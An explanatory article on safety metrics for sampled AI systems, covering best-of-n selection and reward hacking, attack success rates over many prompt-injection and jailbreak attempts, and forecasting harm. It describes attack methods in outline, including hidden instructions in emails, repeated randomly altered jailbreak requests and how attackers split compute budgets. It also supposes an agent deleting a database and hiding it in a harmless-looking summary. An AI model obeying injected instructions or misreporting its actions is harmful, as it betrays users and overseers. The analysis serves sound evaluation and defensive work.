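In practice, harmful answers don't all get the same score, and the highest-scoring ones matter most. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows this in a simulation. A filter accepts 40% of candidates, and one in 40 of those is harmful. The harmful candidates score much lower than the safe ones on average, but their scores vary five times as much. Delivered harm rises from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, because the highest score among thousands of candidates nearly always belongs to a harmful answer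 that the scorer badly overrated. When the scores of harmful and safe candidates vary equally, delivered harm falls to zero by n = 32.

### How far selection can move a model

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n delivers a particular answer y. Let F(y) be the chance that a fresh sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The system delivers y if all n samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. If no two different answers tie, the probability is

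F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The difference between F(y) and F⁻(y) is the answer's original probability. Factoring the expression gives that probability multiplied by a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so selection can make any answer at most n times as likely. If a model writes working malware once in a million answers, best-of-16 will deliver it at most 16 times in a million, even if the scorer ranks malware above every other answer.

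Delivering the highest-scoring of n answers multiplies a rare answer's probability by about n · u^(n−1), where u is the share of other answers it outscores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this expression in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* as the density of the delivered answer's score percentile. The rare answer becomes more common only when u is above n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 63% for n = 4, 83% for n = 16 and 94% for n = 64. If a rare harmful answer outscores 80% of safe answers, best-of-16 therefore makes it less common, but best-of-4 makes it about twice as common.

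Researchers usually measure the total effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the original probabilities P and the probabilities Q after selection, it is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) · log [Q(y) / P(y)]

The KL divergence of delivered answers from single samples is the average, over delivered answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability. It is zero if selection changes nothing. When the system generates n answers and delivers one, no answer becomes more than n times as likely, so the divergence can't exceed log n. A tighter limit is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, these limits are 2.77 and 1.84, using natural logarithms.

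Beirami and colleagues prove that the tighter expression, which several papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be large. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider family of divergences. The divergence at one end of that family measures the largest increase in any answer's probability, and its bound is log n, which again corresponds to a factor of n.

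KL divergence is a poor guide to how selection affects harm, although a small value is sometimes taken as a sign that selection has preserved a model's behaviour. With p = 1% and n = 16, a scorer that always ranks harmful answers first and is otherwise random raises delivered harm to 14.9% with a divergence of only 0.27. A scorer that ranks answers by politeness, regardless of harm, could produce a divergence of nearly 1.84 and leave delivered harm at 1%.

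### Choosing the scorer's mistakes

A scorer only approximates what the developer wants, so choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours both good answers and answers whose scores are too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Researchers call it reward hacking when more selection raises the score but lowers the true quality.

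Because selection can multiply any answer's probability by at most n, it also limits the scorer's error on delivered answers. If the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is ε, selection can multiply the mean squared error by at most n, so the root-mean-square error on delivered answers is at most ε√n. A scorer that is typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by 0.5 on the best of 100 answers. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the quality lost grows roughly as ε√n, which proves that the bound isn't just a loose one.

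They also tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an open-source reward model as the scorer. Accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the scores of the delivered answers kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K. Both papers propose pessimistic selection methods, which give less weight to high scores that may be errors, and report that performance with these methods didn't fall as n grew. Maths problems are useful here because the correct answers are known, but a wrong sum isn't a harmful answer, so these experiments support the mechanism but can't show how often it produces harm.

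In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the scorer was perfect on 95% of 60,000 answers to one prompt but ranked the top 5% in reverse order. When n was about 50 or more, a gentler selection rule, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, delivered answers about 10% better than best-of-n did. They also trained small scorers on a larger reward model's judgments, some of which they had deliberately mislabelled, and applied these scorers to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They used the larger model's score as a stand-in for true quality, and in some runs the quality of the delivered answers peaked and then declined.

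Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that is too general. According to the theorem, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, whatever the relation between score and quality. If that were so, a developer who saw harm fall and then start to rise could be sure that any larger n would be worse. But suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful and outscore 40% of the safe ones, and another 0.1% are harmful and outscore 99%. Delivered harm is then 1.1% at n = 1, about 0.6% at n = 5, 3.6% at n = 100 and 0.003% at n = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold if quality has only one peak or one dip as the score increases. Developers can't assume that about harm, so they need to test at the n they plan to use.

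### A filter followed by a scorer

Many systems first use a safety filter to reject harmful candidates, then deliver the highest-scoring of the rest. This helps less than the filter's accuracy suggests. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the filter catches 90% of harmful answers and passes every safe one. With one candidate, the system delivers a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. With 16 candidates and a scorer that ranks harmful answers highest, it does so 1.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single unfiltered answer.

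Wachi and colleagues tested such a system with real models. They took 714 harmful prompts from three public test sets and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, then labeled the delivered answer as harmful or not. They repeated the selection with the candidates in 100 random orders to get results for smaller values of n.

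Delivered harm rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. A second experiment kept the same answers, filter decisions and harm labels but replaced the Beaver reward model with Skywork, and delivered harm fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. A metric that counts whether the candidate set contains a harmful answer would have given the same results in both experiments, because the candidate sets were identical. It could only increase with n, so it could not show whether delivered harm was rising or falling.

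The researchers also split delivered harm into two parts. In 1.6% of cases at n = 256, every answer that passed the filter was harmful, so the scorer had no safe option. In the other cases of delivered harm, the scorer ranked a harmful answer above at least one safe answer that had also passed, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The difference may arise because the safe answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, and a scorer that mainly rewards helpfulness will tend to give refusals lower scores.

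With Google's ShieldGemma as the filter instead of Llama Guard, and with Beaver as the scorer, delivered harm rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. When both harmful and safe answers passed the filter, the system delivered a harmful one 35% of the time. These figures imply that about 40% of the final candidate sets still contained a harmful answer after filtering, nearly three times the rate of delivered harm.

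The percentages leave out prompts for which the filter rejected every candidate and the system gave no answer. With ShieldGemma, the share of such prompts fell from 14% at n = 1 to 1% at n = 256. If those prompts count as harmless, the share of all prompts that received a harmful answer rose from roughly 10% to 15%, a larger increase than the published one. A system with more candidates has more chances to find an answer that passes the filter, including on prompts where giving no answer would have been best.

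All the prompts were harmful requests and the model was fairly small, so these rates are far higher than ordinary users would see. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, but the comparison between Beaver and Skywork used the same labels for both, so the reversal is more convincing than any single percentage.

### Selecting for safety

The obvious remedy is a scorer that ranks harmful answers last. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) looked for one among measures that need no separate safety model. Perplexity and self-certainty, which measure how confident a model is in its text, help to pick correct answers to maths problems, but neither separated safe answers from unsafe ones, so a scorer based on them would leave delivered harm close to p. The KL divergence between a model's token probabilities and those of the base model it was trained from was more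 promising. It was lower on average for unsafe answers, which suggests that they come from behaviour that safety training didn't remove.

Wachi and colleagues tried a more cautious selection rule instead of a better scorer. It picks at random among the accepted answers, giving higher-scoring answers a higher chance, and caps how strongly it can favour any of them. This keeps delivered harm below a limit that doesn't grow with n. In their simulation, delivered harm stayed near 2% even at n = 8,192. But with the Skywork scorer, the cautious rule delivered more harm than plain best-of-256 (8.7% against 6.8%), because it relied less on scores that happened to favour safe answers.

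*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) combines selection with a second, safety-trained model that steers the first one as it writes. With a single candidate and no judge, the method still achieves about 80% of its safety gain, so most of the gain doesn't come from choosing between answers. This version takes roughly twice the usual computation, while the full gain takes three candidates, a judge and about five times the computation.

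The paper also shows that filters based on Llama Guard blocked nearly all the harmful requests but led to refusals of about 34.5% of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. *ALIGNBEAM* refused 22.3% of those harmless requests, but only 79.6% of the harmful requests in one of the main tests. Neither the expected-harm metric nor the presence metric counts refusals of harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would score perfectly on both.

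The system also needs something to deliver when every candidate fails. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examined 432 candidate sets, each made up of an agent's current program and two proposed revisions. The selection rule took the cheapest program that passed the public safety checks. With all 24 checks in use, no program passed in 25 of the sets. Keeping the current program in those cases left an unsafe program running in 14 of them, or about 3% of all sets. Returning instead to the program that the line of revisions started from gave a correct program every time. The 3% is a rough figure because the 14 cases came from only three lines of revisions.

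### When the system shows or runs several answers

When the user receives every candidate, the right measure is whether any of them is harmful. If a writing assistant shows three drafts and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the user has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one harmful draft. Ranking the drafts with a scorer does not reduce this chance. The same measure applies when an attacker collects many answers and keeps the most useful one, because the attacker, rather than the system, selects the answer.

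Discarded answers can also do harm if they involve actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that coding agents make many tool calls that change things outside the model, such as files and live systems. To test new models on past tasks safely, OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the tools' responses. A company that runs 16 copies of an agent on a live system and keeps the best result has no such protection. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of deleting something important, the chance that at least one does is 14.9%, even if the scorer always picks a copy that didn't.

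If each copy works in its own isolated environment and the system applies only the selected copy's changes, delivered harm becomes the right measure again. This depends on the isolation working and on testing what agents do, not only what they report at the end, since an agent could delete a database and then write a harmless-looking summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes agent tests that judge the model's actions as well as its final response.

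### Testing the deployed system

Developers often test the underlying model and treat the results as a guide to the product. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which do extra computation in parallel for each request, possibly by choosing between complete answers or combining them. OpenAI considered the safety results for GPT-5's ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat the tests on it. It generally did the same for GPT-5.5, but tested the Pro version separately where it thought the extra computation could materially change the risk.

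The Pro version scored higher on some of those separate tests. On a biochemistry test, it scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%. On questions about the practical know-how needed to create biological threats, the Pro version scored 81.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%. These tests measure capability, not how often a system gives harmful answers, but they show that parallel computation can raise a safety-relevant score above an expert baseline that the ordinary model doesn't reach.

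*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the lack of separate safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro and argued for testing the best system available. It also suggested that outsiders could approximate a Pro version through best-of-n selection, by sampling the ordinary model several times and asking another model to choose the best answer.

Testing a model on its own helps predict what happens if a filter fails. OpenAI ran its main content-safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the product's other safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. But such a test doesn't measure the harm rate that users experience. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower than the model's own, because other safeguards block some harmful answers. That is reasonable for a filter that only blocks answers, but a scorer can raise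 the rate as well as lower it.

An expected-harm metric for a product should therefore use the delivered answer. The tester runs the full system on each prompt, with the same number of generated answers, scorer, filters and fallback as the real product, and has the judge label only the answer it delivers.

A tester doesn't have to generate a new candidate set for every run. Suppose they have m answers to a prompt, each with a score and a harm label, and rank them from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank m). If the system picked the best of n answers drawn at random from these, it would deliver the answer with rank i with probability

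C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n)

because the other n − 1 answers must all come from the i − 1 that rank lower. Adding this up over the harmful answers gives an unbiased estimate of delivered harm, in the same way that the subset formula does for presence. If one of 100 answers is harmful and it has rank 90, the estimate for n = 8 is 3.7%, while the presence estimate from the same answers is 8%. The tester can repeat the calculation for another n or another scorer without sampling again, and should do so whenever the developer changes either one, even if the model itself stays the same.

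## Attackers who can try many times

An expected-harm metric averages over prompts that a tester chose, but an attacker can choose different prompts and resend them after a refusal. If one prompt in a set of 10,000 has a 10% probability of producing harm and the rest are perfectly safe, the expected-harm score is 0.001%, yet an attacker who finds that prompt needs about ten tries on average. An attacker usually loses little from a failed try, so they care about whether any try works and how many it takes.

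### Attack success rate at k

The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves at least once in k attempts. It is a presence metric. The chance that one attempt at goal x succeeds, p(x), depends on both the attack and the model. ASR@1 is the expected-harm metric under the same attack.

Some of the best public data on ASR@k concern prompt injection, in which a third party attacks a user by hiding a malicious instruction in material that the user's AI agent processes. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might read an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports attack success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, which describe a new model's test results.

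### Testing for one shared probability

If every attempt on every target had the same chance of success, ASR@1 would be enough to predict the success rate at any k. This can be checked against Anthropic's launch chart for Claude Opus 4.5, which compares five models at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) transcribes the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The numbers come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table's fourth column shows the success rate that a shared probability would predict for ten attempts.

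| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Prediction for 10 | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% |

The predicted chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is above 99% for all five models, but the actual success rate was lower for each. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would fail on fewer than 1% of targets, but they failed on 37%.

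The prediction for Opus 4.5 is only about 4 points too high at ten attempts, so a tester who stopped there might have accepted it. The error grows with more attempts. About 66% of the targets survived the first ten attempts. The next 90 broke only 44% of those, whereas a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt would have broken nearly 99%.

### Why later attempts achieve less

One explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Attacks succeed on the easy ones early, so later attempts are mostly against the hard ones. This is an effect of the presence formula's concavity. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the targets and no chance on the other 37%. The success rates would then be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100, almost exactly the rates the chart shows for Opus 4.5.

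The other explanation is that the attempts aren't independent. If a model has learned to ignore one type of hidden instruction, ten variations on it will probably all fail. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 21 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, the same as the 100 real attempts achieved.

Both explanations are plausible for this benchmark. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the benchmark's goals range from leaking confidential data to making unauthorised payments, and these may well differ in difficulty. The attacks came from an online arena where thousands of people refine them, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models, so the selected attacks may share the same few ideas.

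If 37% of the targets can't be broken, an attacker gains nothing from continuing, but if the attempts were too similar, a new type of attack could break many of the targets that survived. The three success rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a record of which attacks succeeded on which targets could help.

The 63% also depends heavily on the choice of attacks and the grading. In its system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives an attack success rate of only 16.5% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts on the same benchmark. This figure covers only instructions hidden in outside material, and Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors by then. The launch chart probably also covered attacks by users, which raised success rates for every model in the original test. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 14.8% without extended thinking (extra reasoning before it answers)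 and 21.7% with it. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the difference between 14.8% and 16.5% is about a third of one scenario.

### Opus 4.6 in two settings

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. In coding tasks, Shade achieved none of its goals, even with 200 attempts at each. In tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts achieved 78.6% of the goals, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. Safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. If every attempt at every goal had a 17.8% chance of success, practically all the goals would have been achieved within 200 attempts, so this test is even stronger evidence against the simple model than the launch chart is.

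The zero for coding is still consistent with a success probability of up to 1.5% per attempt, which is the limit the 3/n rule gives for 200 failures at one goal. The rule also assumes that future attacks will be like the ones in the test. In an earlier test, Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 in a graphical interface with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of the attacker, and the success rate against the same model rose to 78.6%, still at 200 attempts. Improving the attacker can therefore raise the success rate far more than increasing k.

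The two metrics also gave different results for the stronger attacker. With extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 17.8% on Opus 4.6, which is about a third lower. At 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% for both models. The newer model would help a company whose attackers get one attempt, but this test gives no evidence that it would help against an attacker who gets 200.

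Without extended thinking, the ranking of Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 depended on the number of attempts. Sonnet was safer at one attempt (19.0% against 35.4%) but less safe at 200 (92.9% against 85.7%). The figures at 200 correspond to 13 and 12 goals out of 14, however, so the models differed by only one goal at that point.

### Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with partners including the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and reports attack success at up to 15 attempts.

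A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would have been about 3% and 38%, so both models again did better than predicted.

The choice of metric changes the size of the difference here but not the ranking. The difference is roughly fifteenfold at one attempt and tenfold at 15. An attacker with one attempt against Sol had a better chance of succeeding than one with 15 attempts against Opus 5.

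Anthropic was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and the test conditions differed. It tested Claude models without extra safeguards, and other companies' models through their public services, which may have included some. That difference would favour Sol. The attacks came from a public competition, so a model that took part could also look worse than one that didn't. Anthropic gives this as the reason the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

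### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

For tests with Shade, the Opus 5 card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once in 200 attempts. The first figure weights harmful outputs by their probability and the second counts rare ones, so together they show how different patterns of success can produce the same average.

With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of Shade's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54% in a graphical interface. The expected-harm scores are almost equal, but Shade broke 13 of 40 scenarios in coding and only 1 of 14 in the graphical interface. If all attempts had the same chance of success, Shade would have broken about two thirds of the scenarios in each setting.

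All the successes in the graphical interface came from the one broken scenario, where about 7.6% of attempts worked, so one fix might remove the whole measured risk. In coding, Anthropic would have to look at 13 scenarios. An attacker who can reach the same private data in several ways would also prefer coding, because they could choose whichever of the 13 scenarios suited them.

Whether a safeguard appears to help can also depend on the metric. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks with and without probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The fall amounts to about three successes in 8,000 attempts, and chance could explain both changes. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the same probes improved both metrics, cutting successful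 attempts from 7.03% to 2.09% and broken scenarios from 23 to 15.

### A law for large numbers of attempts

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts at every goal, so researchers have looked for a way to predict it from fewer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) studied jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get around a model's refusals. The attack sends many randomly altered versions of a request. As *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes the result, success followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts, N:

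−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR@N) is close to the share that haven't, so under the law each tenfold increase in attempts reduces that share by the same factor. But the exponent b, which sets that factor, varied with the attack, the model and the judge, and the law didn't explain why.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, from January 2026, offers an explanation and a prediction method called SABER. The method has four steps:

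1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), so α determines how common probabilities near 0 are, and β does the same for probabilities near 1.
3. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
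4. Use the resulting law to predict success at a larger N.

The law comes from averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance that a request survives N attempts, over the Beta distribution. For large N, the surviving share is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When ASR@N is close to 1, this matches the earlier law, with α in place of b.

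The share of requests that survive N attempts follows a power law, even though each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially with N, because most surviving requests have a p below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a p below a small value ε is proportional to ε^α. Setting ε to 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−α).

A small α therefore means that many requests are very hard to break, and that success grows slowly with more attempts. With α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the surviving share. With α = 1, they cut it to a tenth. (The paper remarks at one point that a small α means rapidly growing risk, which contradicts its own formula.)

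With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for instance, the average chance of success per attempt is 9.1%. The law gives a success rate of about 73% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. If every request had the same 9.1% chance per attempt, attackers would succeed on more than 99.9% of requests within 100 attempts.

### How well the prediction works

To make a prediction, the best-performing version of SABER starts from the success rate it measured at n attempts and uses only α from the fit:

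1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts all fail on 40% of requests and α is 0.3, 1,000 attempts should all fail on about 20%. Errors in β don't affect this estimate because it starts from the measured rate at 100 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate. SABER's average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. The biased shortcut, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points, partly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

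SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Its average prediction was too low for 9 of the 12 combinations, so anyone using it to decide whether a model is safe enough should allow for a somewhat higher rate. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three examples, it predicted that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

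In one comparison, the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. With a single attempt, an attack that uses a specially trained model did better than one that makes random changes to the text of a request. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. If users could try many times, a developer who ranked the attacks by single attempts would have defended against the wrong one first.

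Testing more requests can be more useful than making more attempts at each. In the paper's simulations, estimates of α from 50 attempts per request were nearly as precise as those from 1,000, while adding requests kept improving the estimates. With real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

### Where the law may fail

A Beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so the law predicts that every request will eventually succeed. The paper describes an extension in which a share π of requests can never succeed, and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But with only 100 attempts per request, it is hardly possible to distinguish a success probability of zero from one in 100,000.

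The launch figures for Opus 4.5 show how much this can matter. A Beta distribution fitted to the success rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100, but the reported rate was 63%. A Beta distribution fitted to the rates at 10 and 100 predicts about 80% at 1,000, while the earlier mix with 37% unbreakable targets predicts 63%. SABER uses the counts for each target, so this isn't a full test of it, and the attempts may not have been independent. Still, a tenfold extrapolation from summary figures could be wrong by 20 percentage points.

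SABER's own tests covered only models that were easy to break. Every combination had a success rate above 70% at 1,000 attempts. Against a model like Opus 5, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded on 2% of scenarios, a test might produce too few successes to estimate α reliably.

The method also predicts the success rate as measured by the judge, including the judge's mistakes. It treats the attack, the answer and the judge's verdict as one random draw, so harmless answers wrongly flagged as harmful count as successes and accumulate as the number of attempts, N, grows. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER predicted both to within about 1 percentage point, but it can't show which is closer to the true rate.

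### Spending compute on answers

Each attempt takes computation, and some attacks take far more than others. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as a fixed amount of computation that the attacker can divide between improving the prompt and sampling more answers to it. Most published attacks that refine a prompt use nearly all their computation on refining it. For the GCG attack with its usual settings, generating the one answer that is scored takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

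Moving some of that budget to sampling raised the measured success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. It also let attackers match the original success rates with as little as a hundredth of the computation. This comparison held total computation equal, which the comparison between one sampled answer and the best of 392 did not. The result supports the view that single-answer tests make models look too robust. Beyer and colleagues also found that sampling could change which model looked safest.

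Both figures are the best cases, however, and the judge was StrongREJECT, so false alarms may account for part of the gain.

### Repetitions that add nothing

A count of attempts is only meaningful if the attempts can have different outcomes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discovered this through a fault in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. In one part, they sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers it generated were in effect copies of one attempt. They changed the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

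One recommended check is to divide the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. A low result is a warning but doesn't prove a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high result doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, since 100 differently worded refusals could all reflect the same firm decision to refuse.

Defences can also differ in how much an attacker gains from repetition. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. When the model itself checked each request before answering, it stopped 99.8% of attempts. A separate classifier that screened requests stopped 95.6%. The self-check let through about a twentieth as many attempts, but attackers achieved 12 of the 100 goals against the self-check and 10 against the classifier.

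The classifier's failures must have been concentrated on a few goals, where attempts succeeded repeatedly, while the self-check's rarer failures were spread more thinly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-check is vulnerable to repetition because the model samples its safety decision randomly, so each attempt gets a new decision. They suggest screening with a separate, non-random step. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show that the classifier is better, but the self-check's huge advantage on single attempts didn't carry over to repeated ones.

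### Choosing k for a real attacker

A common objection to large values of k is that they don't represent any real attacker. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive. Shade can practise on the exact test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system is set up and risks detection with each attempt. In its browser tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model saw, but a real attacker would also have to get the agent to visit the page containing the injection.

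This is a good reason not to read a success rate at 200 attempts as a forecast. But it doesn't justify using a single attempt (k = 1), which assumes that an attacker gives up after one failure. It is better to choose k based on the cost of an attempt, the limits on how often someone can try, and the chance of getting caught.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker banned. If the attacker continues until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

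p / [p + (1 − p)d]

With p = 0.1% and d = 5%, this is about 2%. With 1,000 unrestricted attempts at the same request, the chance of at least one success is 63%, so using that figure would greatly exaggerate the risk to a service with good detection.

When d is much larger than p, the attacker's chance of success is close to p/d, so halving p halves that chance, just as it halves the expected-harm score. Good detection therefore makes the expected-harm metric a reasonable guide against determined attackers. But detection protects less if they can easily open new accounts. With 20 accounts, the 2% chance rises to about 33%.

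When a model's weights are downloadable, attackers can run it on their own computers, where nobody can ban them and only the cost of computation limits the number of attempts. If an attempt costs a cent, 10,000 attempts cost $100, which is little for someone who expects to earn thousands from working malware, so a k of 10,000 would be realistic.

Attackers can also practise where the target's owner can't see them. In the Opus 5 coding tests, Shade had trained on earlier models before it attacked the new ones. An attacker who does the same might make thousands of attempts against a model they control and only one or two against the real target. Detection can limit only the attempts on the real target, so a test at a small k should use attacks that are already refined. Even a single attempt can then be dangerous. Shade succeeded in 17.4% of its coding attempts against Opus 4.8 when the model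 ran without extended thinking or safeguards.

Since k depends on the product and the attacker, developers should publish success rates at several values of k and, ideally, the number of successes for each goal. A bank that blocks accounts after five suspicious requests could then look up k = 5, while a company that plans to release a model's weights could look at the largest k available.

An attacker using prompt injection can also get many attempts without repeating anything. As Anthropic points out, one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, 200 users will be victims on average. Limits on how often one person can send requests won't prevent this, because the attacker posted the instruction only once. Each victim is harmed separately, so the expected number of victims is the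 better measure here.

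## Harm across millions of ordinary conversations

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to break it. They ask for recipes, essay feedback or help with code, and a small share of the answers are harmful anyway. To estimate how much harm this causes, a developer needs to know how often each kind of prompt arrives, as well as how often the model answers it harmfully. If w(x) is the share of all messages that consist of prompt x, then

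harm rate = Σ w(x) · p(x)

This is the expected-harm metric with test prompts weighted according to real traffic instead of equally. Multiplying it by the number of messages gives the expected number of harmful answers. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary service.

| Kind of prompt | Share of messages | Average p(x) | Harmful answers per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 0.1% | 5% | 5 |
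| Borderline requests | 2% | 1% | 20 |
| Everything else | 97.9% | 0.01% | 9.8 |

This model would score 5% on a test of openly harmful requests, while its real rate is about 35 in 100,000. The test doesn't show how common such requests are, and it doesn't measure p(x) for the other two groups, which produce 86% of the harm. If the developer halved p(x) on the openly harmful requests, the test score would halve, but the service would produce only 7% less harm.

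Safety test scores can misrank how often different harms occur. Some of OpenAI's standard safety tests use "challenging prompts", real messages that earlier models answered badly. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of those on graphic violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content. But in actual use, it produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 answers and disallowed sexual content in 110.2, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

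### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe a way to estimate such rates before a model's release. Their method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
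3. Search the new answers for types of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader model label every answer for each tracked type of failure. The share of answers with a given failure is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

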